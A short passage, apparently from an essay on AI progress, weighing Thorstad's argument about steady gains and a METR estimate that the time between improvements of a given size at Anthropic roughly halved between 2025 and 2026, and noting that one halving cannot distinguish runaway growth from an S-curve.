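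Thorstad's point about steady gains is harder to assess, because whether performance in chess or on a benchmark grows steadily or exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. A more natural measure of a feedback loop in AI research is the time until the next improvement of a given size. METR estimates that this time roughly halved at Anthropic between 2025 and 2026. One halving is consistent with both a runaway process and the early part of an S-curve, and we would need to see several more to tell them apart.
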